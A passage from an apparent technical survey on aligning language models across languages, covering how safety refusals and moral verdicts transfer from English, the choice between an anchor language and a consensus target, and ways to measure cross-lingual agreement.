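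On moral questions, this weighting would change little with the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher were evenly split between two verdict tokens, H<sub>t</sub> would be ln 2, and the first factor would still be 0.8. With a 0.90 to 0.10 split, it would be 0.91. To protect contested questions, a team would have to measure the teacher's uncertainty over the verdicts alone.

The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models in those languages and in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese, and compared MSD with 11 other methods. The table gives average MultiJail failure rates over all ten languages for two of the models.

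| Failure rate (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| MPO | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Best other baseline | 14.2 | 6.1 |
| MSD, answers from the student | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| MSD, answers from the teacher | 9.9 | 2.9 |

Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5 to 4.1 percent when the student model generated the answers, even though Swahili was not a training language. General knowledge and mathematics scores did not drop much. MPO did worse than several ordinary preference methods on this model but not in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, so the ranking of methods depends on the model and the data.

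After training on the teacher's answers, Qwen3-8B still failed on 63.8 percent of Swahili requests, which accounts for almost two thirds of its 9.9 percent average failure rate across languages. Its answers were unusable on 57.1 percent of Swahili requests and harmful on 6.7 percent. The model reasoned safely in English but then could not write a proper Swahili reply. The very low Hindi scores that Farid and colleagues found on moral questions may have a similar cause.

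Changes to the teacher had large effects on Llama-3-8B. Removing the reasoning instruction raised the average failure rate from 2.0 to 7.0 percent, and removing the English version of the request raised it to 8.0. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal raised it to 11.6 percent, and the general knowledge score fell from 48 to 19. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from the refusals. Letting the teacher slowly follow the student also harmed Qwen3-8B. At the fastest rate they tried, the failure rate rose from the original 21.7 percent to 35.5, which supports using a frozen copy as the teacher.

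These results partly answer the earlier objection that a dilemma has no reference solution to show the teacher, since the team could give the teacher the English version and let it reason. However, reasoning in English can also make verdicts harsher, as it did in Li and colleagues' comparison with Chinese. Extra severity does little damage on harmful requests, where the right answer is to refuse. But on dilemmas, MSD would train the model to be as severe in other languages as it is in English, and its objective doesn't distinguish added severity from better understanding.

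The method also assumes that the model already behaves well in the stronger language. For refusals, researchers can check this by counting the model's harmful answers in English.

### Aligning the prompts instead of the answers

Another approach leaves the answers alone and makes the model process translated prompts in the same way. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in English. For each training request, they take the model's internal state at the last token of every translation, pass it through a small linear layer, and scale the result to length 1. They then stack these vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If s<sub>1</sub> is the largest, the loss for one request is

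$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The loss is smallest when all the vectors lie on one line. With two languages and τ = 1, perpendicular vectors have singular values of 1 and 1 and a loss of 0.69. If the cosine similarity is 0.5, the values are 1.22 and 0.71, and the loss is 0.47. Identical vectors have values of 1.41 and 0 and a loss of 0.22. Exactly opposite vectors also lie on one line, so they give the same values and the same loss. This probably doesn't matter in practice, because translations of one request start out with similar representations.

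The loss contains no verdict. English DPO pairs teach the model to refuse, and the consistency loss spreads that behaviour to other languages. Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 requests in ten languages and tested on 180 more:

| Safe answers (%) | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 93.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
| with English DPO | 99.4 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
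| with English DPO and consistency loss | 99.4 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before training | 95.6 | 94.4 | 18.9 | 81.8 |
| with English DPO | 95.0 | 90.9 | 16.6 | 81.5 |
| with English DPO and consistency loss | 98.3 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

These are among the largest gains from any method in this field, and they required no answers in the other languages. Some of the very low starting scores may again reflect unusable text. Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with MPO. In Swahili, only 4 percent of its answers counted as safe on this test, yet only 0.3 percent counted as successful attacks on MultiJail. Both figures can be right if most answers were neither safe refusals nor harmful.

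Bu and colleagues also measured how often responses to the same request in two languages got the same safe-or-unsafe label. For Qwen2.5-7B, this agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.97. But two unrelated models that each gave safe answers 96 percent of the time would agree on about 92 percent of requests by chance, so most of the rise follows from refusing nearly everything. The reported agreement is also only approximate. Gemma's is 0.999, but its safety rates in the table's ten languages differ too much for agreement to exceed about 0.985 if every language had the same questions.

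A likely reason the method works is that models often fail to recognize harm in their weaker languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* traces failures in low-resource languages to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together inside the model. Giving the Swahili prompt the internal state of the English one would fix that directly. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) use no gradient training. They find a small set of units that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then calculate a weight change that makes harmful prompts in weaker languages produce the English pattern. They report much lower failure rates in eight languages, with little loss of reasoning ability.

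A verdict on a dilemma is less likely to depend on a few such units. The model may identify the employee's promise and the danger to the colleague in both English and Hindi, but weigh them differently in each language. Bu and colleagues include "value stance" among the properties a consistent model should preserve, but they tested only safety.

Even for refusals, the choice of layer involved a trade-off between safety and knowledge. Applying the loss at the final layer gave high and stable safety, but Qwen's average on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7 percent. Applying it at middle-to-late layers preserved more knowledge but made the model somewhat less safe. Gemma's knowledge score rose from 49.3 to 54.6 percent, so the training does not always reduce knowledge.

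### Does the reply have to be in the user's language?

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used no agreement objective. They ran ordinary DPO on refusals in different mixtures of 12 European languages to see how far the training would transfer. They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour other developers had already removed, so that any refusals afterwards came mainly from the new training. The table averages failure rates over all 12 languages:

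| Training data | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| English and five other high-resource languages | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The paper concludes that training in English alone is not enough. This holds for the 70B model, which still had failure rates of 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak after English-only training. But the 8B results suggest the opposite, because the paper's table shows that training on all 12 languages was the worst of the four mixtures for that model, although the text describes it as best for both. The mixtures also differ in size, with 2,889 pairs in the English-only set and 34,668 in the full set.

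The language of the replies helps explain the 8B result. After English-only training, the share of replies in the user's language dropped by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that explicitly making a smaller model reply in the prompt's language can reduce its safety. The small model seems to refuse more reliably when it doesn't have to reply in the user's language. The safest of the existing open models they tested, gpt-oss-20b, almost always refused in English with the same short sentence.

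That may be tolerable for a refusal, since even a user who reads little English will see that the model won't help, but it would make advice about a promise or a contract useless. A team could let the model reason in English and require only the final answer in the user's language, as MSD does during training. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that the 8B models scored better on short writing tasks in low-resource languages when a translation system translated the task into English and the reply back into the user's language. But both solutions make the verdict depend on English reasoning, and the 70B models didn't need them.

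They also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training on English alone left a failure rate of 6.2 percent in Latvian, while training on Latvian alone left 35.0 percent in English. For closely related languages such as Polish and Czech, training on one improved results in the other. If moral training transferred in the same way, teaching the model a verdict in Latvian would have little effect on its verdict in English, even if Latvian speakers had better grounds for theirs.

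The data contain a flaw that would be more serious for moral questions. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, every preferred answer was a valid refusal, but the reviewer considered only 57 of the rejected German answers dangerous. The other 43 pairs taught the model to prefer refusals over answers that the reviewer hadn't judged dangerous.

### Teaching the model which details matter

If every training request is harmful, the model can succeed by learning to refuse anything that sounds suspicious. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) addresses this with templates that turn one request into harmful and harmless versions. A program removes the words that make an English request harmful, translates the remaining frame, and fills the gaps with words in the new language. In an invented example, the frame "How can I buy ⟨substance⟩ without a prescription?"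 is harmless with "vitamin C" and harmful with the name of a controlled drug. Some versions also replace generic terms with local people, groups or events.

Neuwinger and colleagues produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests, and built a test in 60 languages from another 200. On that test, Olmo-3.1-32B refused every English request but failed on 13.7 percent of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B failed more often in English (13.0 percent) than in translation (5.3 percent), so a model's English behavior is not always the better one to copy. Qwen3.5-27B failed on at most 0.5 percent in both, which suggests that some newer models have largely closed this gap. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their data made models better at refusing harmful requests across languages and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

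This part of the method would suit moral questions well. A team could vary just the danger in the machine dilemma, so that the colleague might lose a finger in one version but only hear a faint hum in the other. A model that always answered "acceptable" would then get some training questions wrong in every language, provided someone had decided which details should change the verdict.

### Who decides the right answer

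Zhao and colleagues defend using English as a target by calling safety guidelines universal principles, citing the policies of OpenAI and Meta. They leave values that differ between cultures to future work. The argument works reasonably well for refusals because a developer writes the policy, can state what the model should do, and is responsible for the result. If the model breaks the policy in English, the developer can correct its English responses first and then train the other languages to match.

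The same approach could work for legal questions that name a jurisdiction, with a lawyer checking the English verdicts first. MPO, MSD and the consistency loss on prompts could all be tested on these questions, but the training set would need a mixture of verdicts to show that the model had learned more than one answer.

The confidentiality dilemma has no such authority, and there is no policy for judging whether the English probability of 0.90 is too high. Even with refusal policies, people disagree about borderline cases. Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise reviewed Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts and agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. When they rejected a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

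A developer can still write a policy for dilemmas without choosing a side. The policy could require the model to explain the main considerations and give the verdict "reasonable people disagree" whenever a question meets stated conditions. The developer would then have specified the verdict, and refusal methods could help train it in every language. The developer would still have to decide which questions meet the conditions, and a model that gave this verdict too often would fail to give a clear answer to someone whose colleague was about to lose a finger.

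## Anchor language or consensus

Training needs a target verdict even when no policy covers the confidentiality dilemma. A team can use the verdicts from one anchor language as the target for the others, or compute a consensus target from several languages.

### Five targets for one question

The model in the running example gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.90 in English, 0.40 in Hindi and 0.35 in Swahili. Each target below would bring all three languages to the same place:

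| Target | Calculation | Result for "acceptable" | Verdict changes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| English anchor | Copy English | 0.90 | Hindi and Swahili |
| Hindi anchor | Copy Hindi | 0.40 | English |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.35)/3 | 0.55 | Hindi and Swahili |
| Normalized geometric mean | Cube root of the product for each verdict, rescaled | 0.60 | Hindi and Swahili |
| Vote by language | Count each language's likelier verdict once | Loses 2 to 1 | English |

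The geometric mean is easiest to compute from odds. The three odds of "acceptable" are 9, 0.67 and 0.54. The cube root of their product is 1.48, or a probability of 0.60. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same operation as averaging the log-odds. DCO with equal strengths multiplies the odds without taking the root, so it gives a probability of 0.76.

A change in a single language could reverse each of the consensus verdicts. If the probability fell by slightly more than 0.15 in any one language, the average would drop below one half. If the Hindi probability rose from 0.40 to 0.51, the result of the vote would change.

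The two means differ more when the model is nearly certain in one language. If the Hindi probability were 0.01, the average would be 0.42 and the geometric mean 0.27. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* counts this sensitivity as a strength, because an expert who calls something very unlikely may have a good reason. But, as with DCO, a model may be certain only because it has misunderstood the question. If the Hindi probability were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, whatever the probabilities in the other languages. The average is therefore safer when the model is weak in some languages.

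### How the divergence picks the mean

Instead of picking a formula, a team might look for the target t that is closest to the three verdict distributions on average. The order of the KL divergence then determines the answer. With each language's distribution first,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, t)$$

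where a is the average distribution. Only the last term depends on t, and it is zero when t equals a. With the target first,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \,\|\, p_\ell) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \,\|\, g) - \ln Z$$

where g is the normalized geometric mean and Z is the sum of the cube roots before rescaling, here 0.84. This expression is lowest when t equals g. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) presents both identities as classical results. In the running example, the minimum is 0.140 at a probability of 0.55 in the first case and 0.174 at 0.60 in the second.

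The names "forward" and "reverse" are not used consistently. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) uses "forward" for the order that gives the average, while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for the order that gives the geometric mean. It is safer to check which distribution comes first in the formula.

A team can also choose a consensus without noticing. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models an agent that earns rewards by comparison with its neighbours' beliefs and incurs a KL penalty for departing from each of them. Averaging the rewards is equivalent to one comparison with the arithmetic mean of those beliefs, while averaging the penalties is equivalent to one penalty for departing from their geometric mean. A team that trains Hindi with equal KL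 penalties toward frozen English, Hindi and Swahili distributions, with the trained distribution first in each KL term, has therefore chosen the geometric mean, 0.60, as its target.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds a similar pairing between squared distance and the average, and suggests that philosophers could argue from a preferred distance to a preferred mean, or the other way round. For a moral verdict, though, someone would first have to give a non-mathematical reason why one distance between probabilities matters more than another to the people asking the question.

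### An English target and a combined target in mathematics

The most direct comparison of targets comes from school mathematics. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady and colleagues kept the same reinforcement learning method and changed only the target. They rewarded an answer for being common among the model's answers in the same language, in English, or in all languages together. The table shows average accuracy over 11 languages:

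| Target | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| Each language's own answers | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| English answers | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| All languages combined | 40.9 | 59.6 |

(The 7B model's per-language scores for the combined target average 59.3, the figure in the paper's main results.)

The English target scored 1.4 points higher on the 7B model, and the combined target scored 0.5 higher on the 1.5B model. With one run each and 250 problems per language, both gaps could easily be chance. Elhady and colleagues suggest that the English target did well on the 7B model because English started far ahead, at 78.6 percent against 60.4 for German, the next best language. On the 1.5B model, English led Spanish by less than four points. The explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to confirm it. Elhady and colleagues still prefer the combined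 target because it still works well when English is not dominant.

The two targets nearly tie on average, but their scores differ widely in some languages. With the English target, the 7B model scored higher in Telugu (34.4 percent, against 24.0 with the combined target) but lower in Russian (69.6 against 76.0). On the 1.5B model, the English target was almost 18 points better for Bengali and almost 10 points worse for Spanish.

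The results for English prompts are more surprising. The 7B model scored 66.0 percent with "own answers" and 80.8 percent with "English answers", although the two targets are the same for these prompts. Apart from chance differences between runs, the gap must come from the targets used for the other languages, since all the languages share the model's parameters. Bad targets in weak languages can therefore reduce accuracy in a strong one even when its own target is sound.

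It is harder to say how much comparing languages contributed to the gains. The gap between 48.8 and about 60 on the 7B model suggests that it contributed a lot, but the same model improved about as much after training only on Bengali.

### Which language should move

With DCO, a team can make one language an anchor by degrees. Liu and colleagues trained on English paired with Swahili and on English paired with Yoruba, using the MMMLU knowledge exam. They compared equal strengths with two settings that held one language nearly still by giving it a strength of 0.1 and the other language a strength of 10. The accuracy columns show changes in points:

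| Setting | English accuracy | Other language's accuracy | Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili pair, equal strengths | −4.8 | +2.3 | 49.4 → 59.2 |
| Swahili pair, Swahili anchored | −11.7 | +0.2 | 49.4 → 59.5 |
| Swahili pair, English anchored | slight rise | +4.2 | 49.4 → 56.6 |
| Yoruba pair, equal strengths | −15.9 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 57.2 |
| Yoruba pair, Yoruba anchored | −20.0 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 55.4 |
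| Yoruba pair, English anchored | +3.0 | +1.4 | 45.7 → 51.7 |

Anchoring on English gave the best accuracy in every column and the smallest rise in consistency in both pairs. The Swahili anchor gave the highest consistency in the Swahili pair but lowered English accuracy by almost 12 points. Anyone choosing a target by consistency alone would have picked one of the harmful settings.

The strengths also affected how many answers changed in each language. With English anchored, 18.7 percent of English answers and 54.2 percent of Swahili answers changed. With Swahili anchored, 34.0 percent of English answers and 44.8 percent of Swahili answers changed. In the English-Yoruba pair, 19.0 percent of English answers changed with English anchored, 38.7 percent with equal strengths and 42.5 percent with Yoruba anchored. With English anchored, 59.9 percent of Yoruba answers changed.

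The equal-strength result for Yoruba fits poorly with the theory behind DCO, which predicts that a language in which the model is unsure will have little influence on the product. Most of Liu and colleagues' models were only guessing in Yoruba, yet English lost 15.9 points. Either the model was confidently wrong in Yoruba, or the training did damage that the formula doesn't predict. In both cases, a team can't rely on the model's confidence to limit the influence of a language it barely understands.

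Liu and colleagues warn that these results are not a reason to always favour English. They advise anchoring on whichever language has high quality and high priority, which could be French. They recommend equal strengths when two languages are of similar quality or when a policy requires the answers in both to change. They also suggest tracking the share of changed answers, and lowering the strength of the supposedly stable language if too many of its answers change.

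Comparisons across training methods are less clear. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* trained three models on many languages at once, using preference pairs anchored on English, pairs based on a vote, or DCO. The table gives the range of accuracy changes, in points, over the three models:

| Method | Facts, answered in words | General knowledge, answered by letter | Commonsense, answered by letter |
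|---|---|---|---|
| English-anchored pairs | +1.8 to +18.1 | −2.4 to −0.3 | −13.4 to −1.1 |
| Pairs from a vote | +0.3 to +2.1 | −0.6 to +1.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| DCO | +12.6 to +19.6 | +0.8 to +2.5 | +2.6 to +5.8 |

The English anchor worked with concrete answers such as names but did badly with option letters. The vote had little effect, perhaps because its winning answers were correct only 39 to 60 percent of the time. DCO did better than both, but it differs from them in its loss as well as its target, so this doesn't prove that multiplying probabilities gives a better target than copying English.

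### The case for an anchor

The usual argument for an English anchor is that the model understands English best, people have examined its English behaviour most closely, and English provides a fixed point for the other languages.

Good evidence supports the premise about skill, at least on average and for the models above, but it should be tested for each model and task. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, failed more often to refuse harmful requests in English than in translation. Even a language that is best on average is not best on every question, so anchoring to English loses any answers the model got right only in Hindi.

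The premise about review holds for refusals, where developers test English heavily against a written policy. But probably no one has checked whether 0.90 is the right probability for warning a colleague about a machine. An anchor would make this check easier, because reviewers could read 2,000 verdicts in one language instead of 24,000 in twelve. If they corrected the verdicts as they read, however, the reason to trust the target would be the reviewers and their standard, rather than the use of English.

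*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) leaves the model's English states unchanged and adjusts other languages relative to them. It can do this because it changes internal states while the model runs, without retraining it. Training changes shared parameters, and nearly a fifth of the English answers changed even when Liu and colleagues anchored English. A team can save the original English probabilities so that the target doesn't drift, but it can save an average across languages just as easily. The anchor's advantage is that adding a language later, such as Urdu, doesn't change the English targets, while every consensus target needs recalculating.

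Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish that Hindi users should get the English verdict, because someone can understand a case perfectly and still be wrong about promises. A defender of the anchor could fairly reply that the model has to give some answer in Hindi, so if it misunderstands the case in Hindi, the English verdict is better. But that is no reason to replace a Hindi verdict that rests on an equally good reading of the case.

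### The case for a consensus

Supporters of a consensus point out that a model may know things in one language that it fails to retrieve in another. Wang and colleagues built CALM on this idea and warn that aligning every language to English wastes what the others contribute. Results on exam questions support them, since both CALM's vote and DCO's exact product beat the best single language.

On a dilemma, the useful contribution from Hindi would probably be a consideration, such as the option of asking the manager to release the employee from the promise. An average of 0.55 only makes the English verdict less certain without adding that consideration, so the user gets no reason for the uncertainty. To share the consideration across languages, the team would have to train on explanations as well as verdicts.

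A consensus depends on which languages the team chooses, although it also appeals because it seems to privilege no community. If the team added Spanish and French, each with a probability of 0.90, the average would rise from 0.55 to 0.69 and "acceptable" would win the vote 3 to 2. If it instead added only Urdu, with the same 0.40 as Hindi, the average would fall to 0.51.

One remedy is to have closely related languages share one weight. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* shows that splitting a voter into identical copies changes neither mean if the copies divide its original weight. Hindi and Urdu would then each have a weight of one sixth, and the average would stay at 0.55. But real languages are not identical copies, so someone must decide to what extent two related languages should be treated as one. Weighting by number of speakers would avoid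 that decision but give the most widely spoken languages the most influence.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* tested whether an English anchor overwrites local answers, using GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local facts and customs. It used a Qwen2.5 model trained on general facts and looked only at questions whose correct answers differ between languages. With English-anchored pairs, accuracy fell by 1.5 points in Chinese and rose by 4.2 in Persian. With DCO, it rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. These changes amount to only a few questions, since the Chinese set has 100 and the Persian set 60. The result is mildly reassuring about training on facts, but neither method was applied to customs or moral verdicts, where an English anchor would push local answers directly toward the English ones.

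A consensus also limits the damage from an error in one language. If a mistake in the English wording lowers the English probability from 0.90 to 0.10, an English anchor lowers the target for every language by the full 0.80, while an average over three languages lowers it by 0.27. This protection is weaker when the same mistakes occur in several languages, which Lim and colleagues found is often the case.

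The Yoruba result points to a more serious problem with a consensus, which has no way to separate dissent from confusion. A Swahili verdict of 0.35 counts the same whether it comes from a different view of promises or from misreading "machine". Supporters can answer this by admitting only languages that pass a comprehension test. That would improve the consensus, but it would also exclude many low-resource languages, whose speakers could be harmed most by a target chosen without them.

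### What English's higher moral scores show

Farid and colleagues found that models usually matched human moral labels best in English, even on UniMoral, where the labels came from speakers of each language. This may not mean that English verdicts are morally better or should be the target.

But UniMoral scores English verdicts against the labels of English-speaking annotators and Hindi verdicts against those of Hindi-speaking annotators. A model could score well in English and badly in Hindi even if its English verdicts match the Hindi speakers' labels no better than its Hindi verdicts do. Copying the English verdicts into Hindi might therefore raise the Hindi score or lower it.

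A better test would translate the Hindi dilemmas into English, ask the model in English, and compare its verdicts with the original Hindi labels. If the English verdicts matched those labels better than the Hindi verdicts did, an English anchor would help by the annotators' standard. A test on CMoralEval, a dataset of Chinese origin, came close to this design. The models matched its Chinese labels best when asked in Russian. Russian presumably has no special connection to Chinese morality, so the ranking probably reflects how well the models handled the task in each language. Even in Russian the match was poor, so none of the languages tested would have been a good anchor for those labels.

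Accuracy can therefore justify using an anchor language to understand a case. There are correct answers to whether the employee made a promise, whether the colleague knows about the danger and how badly the machine could hurt her, and the model may find them more reliably in English. Accuracy can also justify an anchor for verdicts when everyone affected accepts the same standard, such as the law of a named country. On the confidentiality dilemma, the disagreement is partly about the standard itself, and scoring the model against one group's labels can't settle which group's labels to use.

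### Whose consensus would it be?

Readers can also easily mistake a consensus among a model's languages for agreement among people. The 0.55 is an average of three outputs from one model, and no Hindi or Swahili speaker took part in producing it.

Outputs in different languages draw on partly different texts. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model, for passages that matched its moral reasoning. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the response, including about 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. For Hindi and Arabic responses, however, English pages dominated the ten most frequent sources. These matches don't prove that a page caused a verdict, but they suggest that the verdicts in different languages are neither independent of each other nor simply copied from English.

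A model can draw on local text without representing local opinion. Farid and colleagues compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the annotators' values. Many researchers consider care for others a widely shared value, but even it was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages.

To represent a human consensus, a team would have to ask people. It could survey speakers of each language about the dilemma and use the distribution of their answers as the target, much as Ma and colleagues did with American opinion surveys. It would still have to choose whom to ask and how to combine their answers, but the result would at least describe human opinion. An average over model outputs should have a more modest label, such as "the model's average verdict in three languages".

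### A comparison with treaties

Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), when a treaty is authenticated in several languages, each text is equally authoritative unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails if they diverge. Interpreters presume that the terms have the same meaning in every text. If a difference remains after ordinary interpretation, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

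A treaty's prevailing text resembles an anchor language, but its status comes from the parties' agreement, not from the quality of its drafting. This is a reason not to infer English's authority from its accuracy. The default rule, which applies when no text prevails, isn't much like a consensus target, because interpreters look for a reading that fits the treaty's purpose instead of averaging the texts or counting votes.

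The comparison with treaties is limited because treaty parties negotiated a common text and can agree in advance which version prevails. Speakers of English, Hindi and Swahili have made no such agreement about a model's verdicts, and a moral dilemma has no drafters whose purpose could settle a disagreement between languages. For a legal question about a multilingual treaty or statute, the model should follow whatever rule that law sets for its language versions.

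### Choosing a target

These considerations suggest separating the reading of a case from the judgment about it. A team could work through each group of questions in this order:

1. **Look for an outside standard.** If a question names a jurisdiction, use a verdict that a lawyer has checked. If a written policy covers the question, use the policy. Both make the choice between an anchor and a consensus unnecessary.
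2. **Test comprehension.** Ask about the facts of the case in every language, for example whether the colleague already knows about the danger. Compare the answers with a key.
3. **Anchor comprehension where it is weak.** Train the weaker languages on the correct factual answers, or on those from the language that scored best. Leave the verdicts out of this training.
4. **Measure the verdicts again.** If they now agree, stop.
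5. **Compare the possible targets.** If the anchor, both means and the vote all favour the same verdict, the remaining choice affects only its strength. If they conflict, treat the question as contested.
6. **Decide who sets a contested verdict.** The developer can write a policy, such as answering "reasonable people disagree", or use survey answers from people. Without either, it can average the languages that passed the comprehension test and publish the weights, or leave the difference in place.

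Computing the consensus before comprehension training can change the result. Suppose that the training raises the Swahili probability of "acceptable" from 0.35 to 0.80 and leaves Hindi at 0.40. The average across the three languages then rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the majority vote switches to "acceptable". If the team had computed the consensus first, it would have counted a misreading of the case as a moral objection. Bilingual reviewers should then check whether the wording, the facts or the weight given to the promise explains the Hindi verdict.

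Comprehension training could still change verdicts by accident. The factual questions should avoid loaded words such as "betray", and the team should track verdicts in a language that already passed the comprehension test. If those verdicts also move toward the English ones, the training has probably changed more than the model's understanding of the facts.

A team might choose the anchor language by subject, using German for German law, if lawyers find that the model answers those questions most accurately in German, and English for Californian law. It might also require the same verdict in every language but let the arguments differ. A Hindi answer could then reach "acceptable" by discussing when a promise stops being binding, while an English answer starts from the risk of injury.

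## Checking what the training changed

Training toward almost any target, whether the English verdict or an average verdict, raises agreement between languages, even when it copies mistakes from one language to another. To find out what else changed, a team has to ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare its verdicts with the law, human judgments and its own earlier answers.

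### The test questions

The test needs several kinds of question, because more agreement is good on some and a sign of damage on others.

| Kind of question | Example | What to look for after training |
|---|---|---|
| An outside standard settles the verdict | Is a 16-year-old's online membership valid in Germany without parental approval? | More languages give the verdict that a lawyer has checked |
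| People strongly agree | May an employee hide a dangerous fault to earn a bonus? | The verdict still matches what nearly everyone says |
| Verdicts should differ | The membership question for California and for China | The verdict changes with the place, in every language |
| The question names no place | The membership question without a country | The model asks where the user lives, or states which law it applies |
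| People disagree | The confidentiality dilemma | The probabilities are near the target, not at 0 or 1 |

A team can find questions on which people strongly agree by surveying speakers of every tested language and keeping the questions on which, say, at least 90 percent of each group give the same verdict. These will be easy questions, so a model that starts getting them wrong has a serious problem. About half should have the verdict "acceptable", so that a model can't do well by condemning everything.

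The team should keep some dilemmas out of training, along with their translations and variants. It should also hold out at least one language and one translator's work. If agreement rises on text from one machine translation system but not on a human translator's, the model has probably learned patterns in that system's output.

It also matters to test the model on new subjects and answer formats. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, training with DCO on facts answered in words barely changed consistency on a general knowledge exam answered by letter. Training on commonsense questions, also answered by letter, raised consistency on the exam by 4.0 to 7.2 points. Training on the exam itself raised it by 7.3 to 12.1 points, though over a slightly different set of languages. A test made up only of workplace dilemmas answered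 by letter would therefore make the agreement seem broader than it is.

A control run helps show what caused a change. The team trains another copy of the model on the same questions with the agreement weight set to zero, then subtracts the control's gains from those of the real run.

Small differences may be due to chance. With 500 questions and 80 percent agreement, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 points. Counting the questions that changed is better. If 60 questions went from disagreement to agreement and 30 went the other way, the gain is 6 points, plus or minus 3.7.

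### Four measures of agreement

Exact agreement, A, is the share of questions on which the model gives the same verdict in two languages. With more than two languages, a team can average A over all pairs, but it should also report the lowest value for any pair, since an average can hide one language that got worse.

Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the matches that would occur even if the verdicts had nothing to do with the questions. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

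$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \qquad C = \sum_v a(v)\,b(v)$$

Here a(v) and b(v) are the shares of questions that receive verdict v in the first and second language, and C is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the model answers "not acceptable" 95 percent of the time in both English and Hindi, whatever the question. Then C is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. The verdicts match on 90.5 percent of questions, and kappa is zero.

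Even a good model can have a low kappa if nearly every question deserves the same verdict, as in most refusal tests. If the model gives the same verdict to every question in both languages, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Balancing the verdicts in the test set avoids these problems for a model that answers well.

Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure defined earlier for training, compares probabilities, so it can detect changes too small to flip a verdict. If a team estimates the probabilities from sampled answers, some of the measured divergence will be sampling noise. Two batches of 20 answers from the same two-verdict distribution have a divergence of about 0.013 on average, compared with 0.148 between English and Hindi in the running example. The team can measure this noise by comparing two batches in the same language.

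RankC is the consistency score that Liu and colleagues used to test DCO. It compares how a model ranks the M answer options in two languages:

$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

P@j is the share of the top j options in one language that are also in the top j in the other. The weights w<sub>j</sub> make agreement on the most likely options count most.

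With two verdicts, RankC gives P@1 a weight of 0.73 and P@2 a weight of 0.27. P@2 is always 1 because the top two always include both verdicts, while P@1 is 1 if the languages agree and 0 if they disagree. The average score is therefore 0.27 + 0.73A, where A is the exact agreement rate, so RankC adds no information to A for two-way verdicts. Languages that disagree on every question still score about 0.27, and verdicts chosen by coin toss would score about 0.63.

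Even with four options, two random rankings score 38 out of 100 on average. Liu and colleagues reported a score of 45.7 for English and Yoruba before training, only about eight points better than chance.

### When agreement rises for a bad reason

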